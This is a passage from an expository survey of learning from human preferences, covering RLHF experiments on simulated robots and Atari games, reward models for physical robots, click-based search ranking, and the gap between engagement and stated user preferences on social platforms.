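| Standard deviation of the rewards | 1 | 0.05 |

The rate of questions fell as training went on. The team wanted a decent reward model from the start but also needed new answers when the policy reached situations the early clips did not show.

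The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The program normalised each network's rewards separately before averaging them, so a network with unusually large outputs could not dominate. A network can easily memorise a few hundred or a few thousand answers, so the team held back about 37% of the data from each one as a check. A penalty on large weights kept the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

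The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people compared. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair was a good candidate if three networks gave clip 1 probabilities of winning of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but not if all three gave 0.5, because then they agreed that the clips were about equally good.

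Most of the judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per pair, or between half an hour and five hours per task. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging the games, they played for five minutes. For the robots, they received a short list of priorities. With the one-legged Hopper, for example, moving to the right mattered most, and height was the tie-breaker.

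These lists qualify the claim that nobody had to write a reward, because somebody still decided what counted and in what order. But the instructions were a couple of sentences in plain English, without weights or sensor readings, so they were far easier to get right than a formula.

### Results on simulated robots

All eight robots existed only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They included a four-legged Ant, a Walker, a Swimmer, a Half-Cheetah, an arm that reaches for a dot, and two balancing tasks with pendulums. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, and the program reads its position and speed exactly. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about learning goals from people than about training physical machines.

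Each task came with a hand-written reward, which the team hid from the agent and used to measure success. They compared training on people's answers with training on answers from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient.

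With 1,400 simulated answers, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. The team suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the policy more to learn from. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that subtle changes in reward scale or in the bonus for varied behaviour could also explain the difference. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced parts of the study, saw signs of the same effect in the game Pong. His reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the paddle hit the ball, although the simulated answers were based only on the score.

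On the Ant task, human feedback produced significantly better results than feedback from the simulated judge. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The better result was therefore due at least partly to the instructions. Each task had only one run with human answers, compared with five for each of the other conditions, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for the reaching arm and the Half-Cheetah.

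### Results on Atari games

The games were harder, and the results varied by game. The reward model received only images, with the score blacked out. With a simulated judge, 3,300 answers were enough for the agents to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually came close but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up, although they clearly learned to play.

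On most games, training with 5,500 human answers worked about as well as training with the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. The human answers often performed about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The team's possible explanations include human error, differences between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of work that concentrated the answers in a few stages of training.

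In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the team suspected that short clips were too confusing to judge. Ibarz and colleagues later found some support for this. Over clips of 25 steps, a reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish between colouring one block and colouring two, while one trained on simulated answers did. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards agreed well with the true score.

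In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. The score rises when the player overtakes other cars, which an untrained agent almost never manages by accident, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Human feedback does not reliably give this advantage. In the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues studied, human answers worked better than simulated ones only in BeamRider. In Breakout and Pong, people's attempts to encourage promising behaviour produced misleading rewards.

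### Behaviours without a reward function

The team also trained three behaviours for which the simulator and the games had no reward. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, and the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

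DeepMind (2017) announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, and gave the backflip as an example. But according to the paper, the researchers made the comparisons for all three new behaviours themselves. They knew exactly what they wanted and how the system worked, so these are best cases. Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour, in a version with a time limit that kept the background from changing. The whole run took about two and a half hours, most of which he spent on comparisons. His answers covered almost every position a car could have on the track, so he thought the reward model might be remembering examples more than generalising from them.

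### Which parts mattered

To find out which parts of the system were necessary, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using simulated judges throughout.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start caused the most striking failure. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, and they probably contained many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model fitted to them captured only part of the goal, and the policy then maximised that part. New comparisons would have shown people the long rallies and let them choose something better. Ibarz and colleagues found a similar weakness even in reward models from successful runs. When they froze such a model and trained a new agent on it, performance in three of nine games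 was far worse than when comparisons continued.

Clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks, the only ones where the team tested this. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. They also took longer to judge, but shortening clips below one or two seconds saved little time because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. The team therefore used clips one or two seconds long.

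The team then replaced comparisons with scores: the simulated judge reported each clip's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the program had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the two methods gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better. The simulated scores were perfect, so the experiment didn't test whether people score consistently. The team also reported no measurements to support their view that people find comparisons easier than scoring.

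Choosing questions by disagreement was the least convincing part. In some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit on Atari and dropped it because it slowed down training. Rahtz had more success with random clips, and wondered whether the method selects too many questions about unusual situations and too few about ordinary ones. In *B-Pref*, however, choosing by disagreement gave better policies than choosing at random on a simulated four-legged robot with 2,000 questions, even though more of the questions ended in ties. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement because of that result. The findings may differ because the method works when the reward model receives exact positions and speeds, but fails when it has to interpret images. The results above fit that pattern only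 roughly, and the judges in *B-Pref* were simulated.

### What it cost

For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25, and that five hours of human work, enough for some 5,000 comparisons, cost about $36. They concluded that further savings in human time would soon matter little, because computing already cost nearly as much as human work. The labour figure assumes the US minimum wage and excludes the time the researchers spent writing instructions and managing contractors.

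The small amount of human effort also depends on agents being able to practice quickly. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, more than 900 hours of play, and people saw about half a percent of it. Training took a day because sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel, faster than a person could play. The table-wiping arm, at ten actions a second, would need 58 days of nonstop operation to take the same number of steps.

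## Learned rewards on robots

A physical robot practises in real time, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a bad attempt can break something. In two experiments from 2026, real robot arms trained for 6,000 and 10,000 steps, far fewer than the Atari agents. People also run out of patience. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık argues that users should not have to answer thousands of questions to teach a robot one task. Yet a robot may need even more comparisons than demonstrations.

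Roboticists first tried to choose more carefully which questions to ask people. More recently, they have trained general reward models on recordings of many robots and tasks, so that a new task needs few or no questions.

### Choosing which grasps to rate

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. An expert rated grasps between −1,000 and 1,000 instead of comparing them. The team accepted that people are better at relative judgements, but cited psychological experiments in which people conveyed between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging something that varied in a single respect, more than the one bit in a comparison. They included noise in the reward model to cope with inconsistent ratings.

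The hand had no camera, so the reward model worked only from the forces at the fingertips. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a rating for each new grasp and also gives a standard deviation, which is large when the forces are unlike any the expert has rated. After every 15 grasps, the program looked for the one most likely to beat the best so far. Leaving out a small adjustable margin, that probability is

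P(improvement) = Φ((μ − f*) / σ)

where μ is the predicted rating, σ is its standard deviation, f* is the value of the best rated grasp, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the best grasp is worth 600. A grasp with a predicted rating of 590 and a standard deviation of 10 has a 16% chance of beating it, while one with a prediction of 500 and a standard deviation of 200 has a 31% chance. The program nominates the second. It then asks the expert only if σ is more than three times the usual noise in the ratings. If the noise is 50 points, a σ of 200 justifies a question and a σ of 100 does not. The robot repeats the chosen grasp so that the expert can rate it.

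This rule selects grasps that might be good rather than the most informative questions, but it still required few ratings. In three runs of 150 grasps each, the expert gave 6, 12 and 27 ratings, and the hand learned a stable grasp every time. The third run needed more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The hand could no longer repeat its best grasps, so it tried others with unfamiliar forces, and the program requested ratings for those until the robot found a new solution. With a simple hand-written reward based on total force, the hand also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it upright.

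The hand then learned to pick up a wooden pestle using the ratings from the first run, without any new ratings. Much of this success probably comes from using a few force readings as input, because a handful of ratings can cover their useful range but not the range of possible camera images.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Daniel's program could query people only about grasps the robot had already made. The program in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) generated new driving trajectories for people to compare, subject to the physics of the car and with other vehicles on the road. It kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and used a rule called volume removal, choosing the pair of trajectories whose comparison would, in expectation, rule out the largest share of them. In simulated driving, the method found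 the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal and proposed choosing questions by information gain instead. To compare the two methods, suppose the program gives equal probability to a passenger being cautious or in a hurry, and can show her one of three pairs of clips.

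| Pair of clips | Chance that she picks the first if cautious | Chance if in a hurry | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical overtakes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Waiting behind a lorry, or overtaking it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Driving normally, or swerving off the road | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

The last column comes from the formula

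information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

where w is a possible description of the passenger and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what she will say, and the second is her own uncertainty when she answers. For the lorry, the program has no idea which clip she will pick, so the first term is 1 bit. Either kind of passenger would be fairly sure, which makes the second term 0.47 bits and leaves a gain of 0.53. If she picks waiting, the probability that she is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With the two overtakes, the program is just as uncertain, but so is she, and her answer reveals nothing. The swerve is easy to judge, but the program can already predict the answer.

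Volume removal gives the overtakes as high a score as the lorry. Any answer about two identical clips halves the weight of both descriptions. The rule counts this as removing half the possibilities, even though the relative probabilities of the descriptions have not changed. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical clips always gets the highest possible score. They think the method has worked in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another pair. The disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used avoids this particular problem.

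A designer can also use information gain to decide when the program should stop asking questions. If the designer sets a minimum expected gain in bits for each question, the program should stop as soon as no question reaches its minimum. With a minimum of 0.6 bits, it would not ask this passenger anything.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 about a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. They also preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated tasks; the team did not test this on the physical robot. Participants first ranked the relevant features in words to make their answers more consistent, so users without that preparation may do worse. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020)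 reports the same advantage for information gain. Bıyık's later overview reports a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over earlier methods such as volume removal.

The calculation depends on a correct model of how people choose, and early versions also needed an engineer to pick the features. Bıyık's group later extended the calculation to neural networks. Finding the best question also takes time, so the group developed a way to choose a varied batch of questions at once so that the user does not have to wait after every answer.

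### Getting more from each label

Other researchers changed what people label or how the robot uses their feedback. In reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve showing how well the task is going at each moment. A reward model trained on these curves then assigns rewards to all the robot's stored recordings, including those made for other tasks, and an off-policy algorithm learns from them. Researchers can reuse the same recordings for the next task.

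PEBBLE (2021), a method for simulated robots, had the robot explore without any reward before people gave feedback, so that they had varied behaviour to compare. PEBBLE also stored all past experience and recalculated the rewards whenever the reward model changed. A simulated Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks and then adapted it to a new task, which reduced the feedback needed for simulated manipulation tasks by a factor of 20.

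Both results count only the feedback on the new task. Hejna and Sadigh also needed labels for the earlier tasks, so the saving depends on how many later tasks can use the same reward model.

### Scoring any robot from video

The reward models of 2026 spread that cost over a very large number of tasks. Most start from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Such a model can score a video of a robot when given the video and the robot's instruction.

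Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, first tested what kind of score works best. They trained models to judge videos of three simulated tasks and used the judgements as rewards. The models' progress scores led to much faster improvement than their yes-or-no judgements of success. The team chose a scale from 1 to 5 because it worked about as well as continuous scores and is easier for people to apply consistently. A score of 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the robot has met every requirement.

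The team also compared several versions of one reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of the rewards and the success of the policies trained on them. This supports testing reward models on recordings before using them on a robot, although the correlation comes from only three simulated tasks.

Public robot recordings contain few failures, because most show a person or a well-trained policy doing the task correctly. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores 5 for that task, gets partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and scores 1 if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and kept the instruction. Language models wrote the alternative instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose score did not fit. The training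 data also included real failures from RoboArena, where people score robots' attempts.

The researchers then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. Their own model with 8 billion parameters was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was built for robotics, had an error of 0.906. No model was best on every kind of robot and scene. The general-purpose models tested were released in 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the newest ones.

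Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the error of a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena episodes, where the failures were real, removing them made almost no difference (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Most of the other test examples came from the same relabelling and clipping process as the training data, so the overall improvement may overstate how much artificial failures help with real ones.

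The team compared rewards from different sources on a physical arm, using two tasks the reward model had not seen. The policy had already learned from demonstrations of other tasks but rarely succeeded at these two.

| Source of reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
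| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between the learned reward and the person is five successes on one task and two on the other. The person gave only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, while the models used the five-point scale. The learned reward clearly helped, but how far it falls short of a person is much less certain.

### Comparisons without a judge

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress scores with comparisons. Progress is easy to label in a successful recording, where the fourth of eight frames, for example, gets 0.5. If a robot lifts a cup, carries it halfway and drops it, the attempt is hard to score but obviously worse than a success. Comparisons can therefore use failed attempts that progress scores would leave out.

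Their data set holds more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The model minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

The first term trains the model to estimate progress at each frame, the middle term to predict which of two videos better fits the instruction, and the last to recognise when the task is complete. The comparison probability comes from a separate output that processes both videos together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model computes it from each video's summed rewards. The robot's reward is the progress estimate, so comparisons affect it only through the parameters that the outputs share.

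The program makes its pairs in three ways. For the table-wiping arm, it could pair a successful wipe with a failed one and label the success as better. It could also pair a wipe with a video of a robot opening a drawer, give the instruction "wipe the table", and label the wipe as better. Or it could play part of a successful wipe forwards and then backwards, so that the crumbs return to the table, and label the version that only runs forwards as better.

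Liang and colleagues tested what the comparisons added by measuring how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using recordings from three institutions. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54 even without any failed recordings, and including failed recordings raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order. All three versions were about equally good at giving rising scores to successful videos, so the comparisons mainly taught the model to recognise failure.

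Policies trained using Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative, by the team's count. The ratio was lowest for learning from a fixed mixture of good and bad recordings, and highest for using Robometer to pick out useful recordings for a robot to imitate. When a robot practised on its own, its success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. The team reports this as a 2.5-fold advantage, which is the average of the two tasks' ratios, but the average success rates were 77.5% and 37.5%, a ratio of about two. These are still large gains, and the one-stage task took no more than 45 minutes of practice.

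Liang and colleagues describe their comparisons as needing no additional human annotation. An engineer's rules, such as "a success beats a failure" and "forwards beats backwards", determined which of two videos was better, so nobody had to watch both and choose. People did control the robots to record demonstrations, write instructions, and score some of the partly successful attempts. The researchers also checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended, because operators sometimes kept recording after they had finished.

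Robometer's training fits Kaufmann and colleagues' broad definition of RLHF only if we count demonstrations and recorded outcomes as feedback. It seems closer to learning from demonstrations, with a loss function borrowed from preference learning. The distinction matters when people want different things. Robometer can learn from its pairs that a table should end up clean, but somebody still has to ask a particular person whether she would like the arm to move more slowly near a vase, because the pairs contain no information about that.

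Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also used the order of frames in place of human judgements. They trained one model to estimate progress, another to recognise completion, and a third to identify which of two frames from the same video is closer to the goal. In simulation, each model improved policies that had learned by imitation, and the progress model helped most. The comparisons may have been less useful than Robometer's because both frames came from a successful recording, so the progress labels already contained their order. On each of four real tasks, weighting the recordings a robot imitated by estimated progress worked better than ordinary imitation. Because vision-language models are slow compared with a robot's controls, the team computed rewards only at intervals during simulated training and reused them in between.

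### Corrections and guidance from users

In some research, the robot still learns from the person using it. Bıyık describes a program for a lower-body exoskeleton, a robotic frame that helps its wearer walk. The program combined numerical ratings with comparisons to find a gait that suited each user. In other work, people commented on a robot's behaviour in ordinary language. This was almost twice as fast as pairwise comparison, because they had to watch only one attempt and could mention whatever mattered to them.

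People also correct robots without being asked. If a kitchen robot is about to spill something, the user will stop it or push its arm away. Bıyık notes that earlier methods often treated every intervention as the same fixed penalty, or ruled out the behaviour that led to it. Both approaches discard what the person did to correct the robot. His group models when people intervene and also when they choose not to, since leaving a robot alone can signal approval.

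Guidance during an attempt can also help a robot that almost never succeeds on its own. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a person or a vision-language model give a robot arm a rough direction to move in. The arm's policy turns random numbers into an action. The program runs this calculation backwards from the suggested movement to find suitable numbers, then forwards again to produce a similar movement that the policy can carry out.

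A small extra network trained on ten guided attempts learned in about a minute to choose those numbers without help. The success rate rose by up to 95 percentage points on some tasks. The team also used guided attempts as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A single success was enough for robots to improve on tasks where the original policy had almost always failed.

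## Clicks, watch time and surveys as preference data

Unlike people who correct a robot or compare two clips to teach a machine, people who use a search engine only want to find a page, but their clicks also show which results looked better to them. Search engines and recommenders were learning from such choices long before anyone hired contractors to compare clips of simulated robots. To use clicks this way, designers had to work out which options the user was choosing between.

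### Clicked results and skipped results

People look at the first ten or so search results and click on the most promising ones, however poor the whole list is, so a click doesn't necessarily mean that the page is good. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, cites evidence from a search engine for computer science pages at Carnegie Mellon University. People judged three ranking methods to differ substantially in quality, yet the average click fell at about the sixth result with all three.

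Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. If a person reads down the list, passes over one result and clicks on a lower one, the lower one probably looked better to her. Suppose she sees five results and clicks on the second and the fifth:

| Result | Clicked? | Preferred to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | No | |
| 4 | No | |
| 5 | Yes | 1, 3 and 4 |

Her two clicks give four of the ten possible pairs. They don't show whether she prefers result 2 or result 5, or how the three skipped results compare with each other. The rule also doesn't put result 2 above results 3 and 4, although she clicked on it and not on them. This is because the search engine had already listed them in that order, so someone who clicks on high results out of habit would produce the same pairs.

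Joachims used the pairs to train a program that scores each result by a weighted sum of features, such as its rank in other search engines and the words it shares with the query. But every pair from his rule places a result above one that was originally listed higher, so a program could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. So for each clicked result, he added 50 pairs that placed it above other results chosen at random. Nobody had made those comparisons, but they kept the new ranking fairly close to the original ones.

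### How position distorts clicks

The rule depends on people looking at the results above the one they click. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports a study that tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students mostly read from the top down, but they skipped some results. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. Before clicking on the fifth, they had looked at the first only 55% of the time. Some of the pairs in the five-result example may therefore include a result the person never looked at.

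Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more, perhaps because Google had put the better result first or because students trusted Google's order. To find out which, the team secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. Separate judges then ranked the results without knowing their original order. In the swapped lists, when the judges thought the first result was better, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges thought the second was better, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. The numbers are small, but they show that position affects clicks even when the lower result is better. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias.

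They also found a quality bias, meaning that clicks on a result depend partly on how good the alternatives are. With the reversed lists, students looked further down and clicked on lower results, but the results they chose were less relevant on average.

Comparisons reduce both problems. The two results in a pair come from the same list, and a person who skips a high result does so despite her trust in the search engine. Preferences from Joachims's rule agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule did about as well on the swapped lists (79.6%) and the reversed ones (83.0%). The team also tried treating a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it. This agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time on normal lists but only 70.0% on reversed ones. On normal lists, a person who always clicked the top result without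 reading anything would have scored 62.4%. A longer version of the study, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that clicks also gave reasonably accurate preferences between results from different searches when people had rephrased the same query.

### Interleaving and dueling bandits

Clicks can also show which of two ranking programs is better. In interleaving, a search engine merges their results into one list, taking turns so that a user who stops at any point has seen almost the same number of top results from each. Position therefore gives neither program much of an advantage, and the user can't tell which program a result came from. Suppose program A's top two results are P and Q, and program B's are Q and T. The merged list starts with P, Q and T. If the user clicks only on T, B wins, because T is in B's top two but not in A's.

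Joachims used this method to compare his trained ranker with Google. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used his search engine, and he trained the ranker on 260 of their queries. In the test that followed, they clicked on more of the trained ranker's top results for 29 queries and on more of Google's for 13. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks. The difference was statistically significant, but the trained ranker relied partly on Google's rankings, since one of its most important features was whether Google had put a page in its top ten.

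With fifty candidate rankers, someone has to choose which pairs to test, and each test may give real users worse results than usual. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed a mathematical framework for this choice. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program repeatedly chooses one option and sees a numerical payoff. In a dueling bandit problem, it chooses two options and sees only which one won, and the better option sometimes loses.

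The program is designed to keep its regret low, meaning the total loss from showing people anything but the best ranker. One way to measure the regret from a duel is to take the best ranker's chance of beating each of the two rankers shown, subtract the 50% chance it would have against an equal, and add the results. If it would beat one 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the regret is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) presents an algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the best that any algorithm can guarantee. The robot experiments had no equivalent loss, because contractors were no worse off for watching a clip of a robot falling over.

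### Bayesian personalised ranking

An online shop's sales records show less about preferences than a search engine's clicks do, because they don't show which products a customer considered and rejected. She may dislike a product she hasn't bought, or she may never have seen it. The usual approach labels every purchase 1 and everything else 0. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) point out in *BPR* that a model that fitted these labels perfectly would give 0 to every product the customer hasn't bought, so it couldn't rank those products to recommend one.

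Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, assumes that a customer prefers each product she has bought to each one she hasn't. The model gives customer u a score x(u, i) for product i, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) writes the loss as an average over all such pairs. For one pair, it has the same form as the loss for a reward model:

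reward model: loss = −log σ(S₁ − S₂), if the person picked clip 1

personalised ranking: loss = −log σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j)), if u bought i and not j

In one version, the program learns a list of numbers for the customer's tastes and another for the product's properties. It computes the score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the customer's numbers are 1 and 0.5. A product she bought has the numbers 1.2 and 0.6, so its score is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. A product she didn't buy has the numbers 0.2 and 0.6, so its score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313, as for the two clips of the table-wiping arm.

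RLHF uses the scores as rewards for training a separate policy, whereas in personalised ranking the scoring model is itself the recommender. It sorts the products by score and shows the customer the top ones. Adding a constant to all of a customer's scores does not change this order, so the missing constant that can reverse a robot's goal is harmless here.

One of the data sets Rendle and colleagues used, from the online shop Rossmann, has 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers from a range of 4,000 products. Pairing each purchase with every product that customer did not buy gives about 1.7 billion pairs, versus 5,500 human comparisons for an Atari game. But each purchase appears in nearly 4,000 pairs, and the average customer made only about 43 purchases, so the pairs contain far less independent evidence than 1.7 billion separate comparisons would.

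The method predicted behaviour well. On a sample of Netflix data, a model trained this way with 8 numbers for each customer and each film did about as well as a model trained by an earlier method with 128. The task was to predict which films customers would rate. The researchers had removed the star values from the data, so a film that a customer had given one star counted as preferred to every film that customer had not rated.

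### What people choose and what they value

Recommenders can also use what people do after they click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over the long term more people kept using the service. Watch time is a form of engagement, which means what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching.

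Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. It is harder to determine whether people value that extra time.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Platforms would have this problem even if they cared only about their users' happiness.

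Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Until that interest runs out, items are worth v each on average, and time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. Each item also has a probability p of making the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, which can keep the user there after the reflective self has had enough. The averages for one session are

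items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a change in p alone has these effects:

| p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

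The platform sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with a net value of zero. But better content also makes sessions longer. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.95, the user again views 20 items, but with a net value of 20. The platform can't tell from session length which of these has happened.

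This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how content varies. When more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model also suggests that visits are a better measure than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Cunningham and colleagues report two results that fit this idea. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than it would have been without the change. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

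*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

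| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

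People preferred the engagement feed overall, but only slightly. Its lead is much larger when measured by behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. For political tweets, the two measures give opposite results. The experiment on stated preferences covers only the first ten tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

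### Problems with asking people

Survey answers are less clearly an improvement on engagement than these results suggest. A platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what people see, so it trains a model to predict the missing answers. This model acts as a reward model. Cunningham and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, one of which reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, the predictions would explain only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

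Answers also depend on the question. Workshop participants often got quite different results from asking whether a post made the reader angry than from asking whether it would make people angry. Nearly everyone chose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also pick a question because it gives a convenient answer. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

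Only a few percent of users touch the settings and buttons that let them say what they want, so these controls don't solve the problem. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. With the default affecting the result this much, neither figure is a reliable measure of how many people prefer hidden likes.

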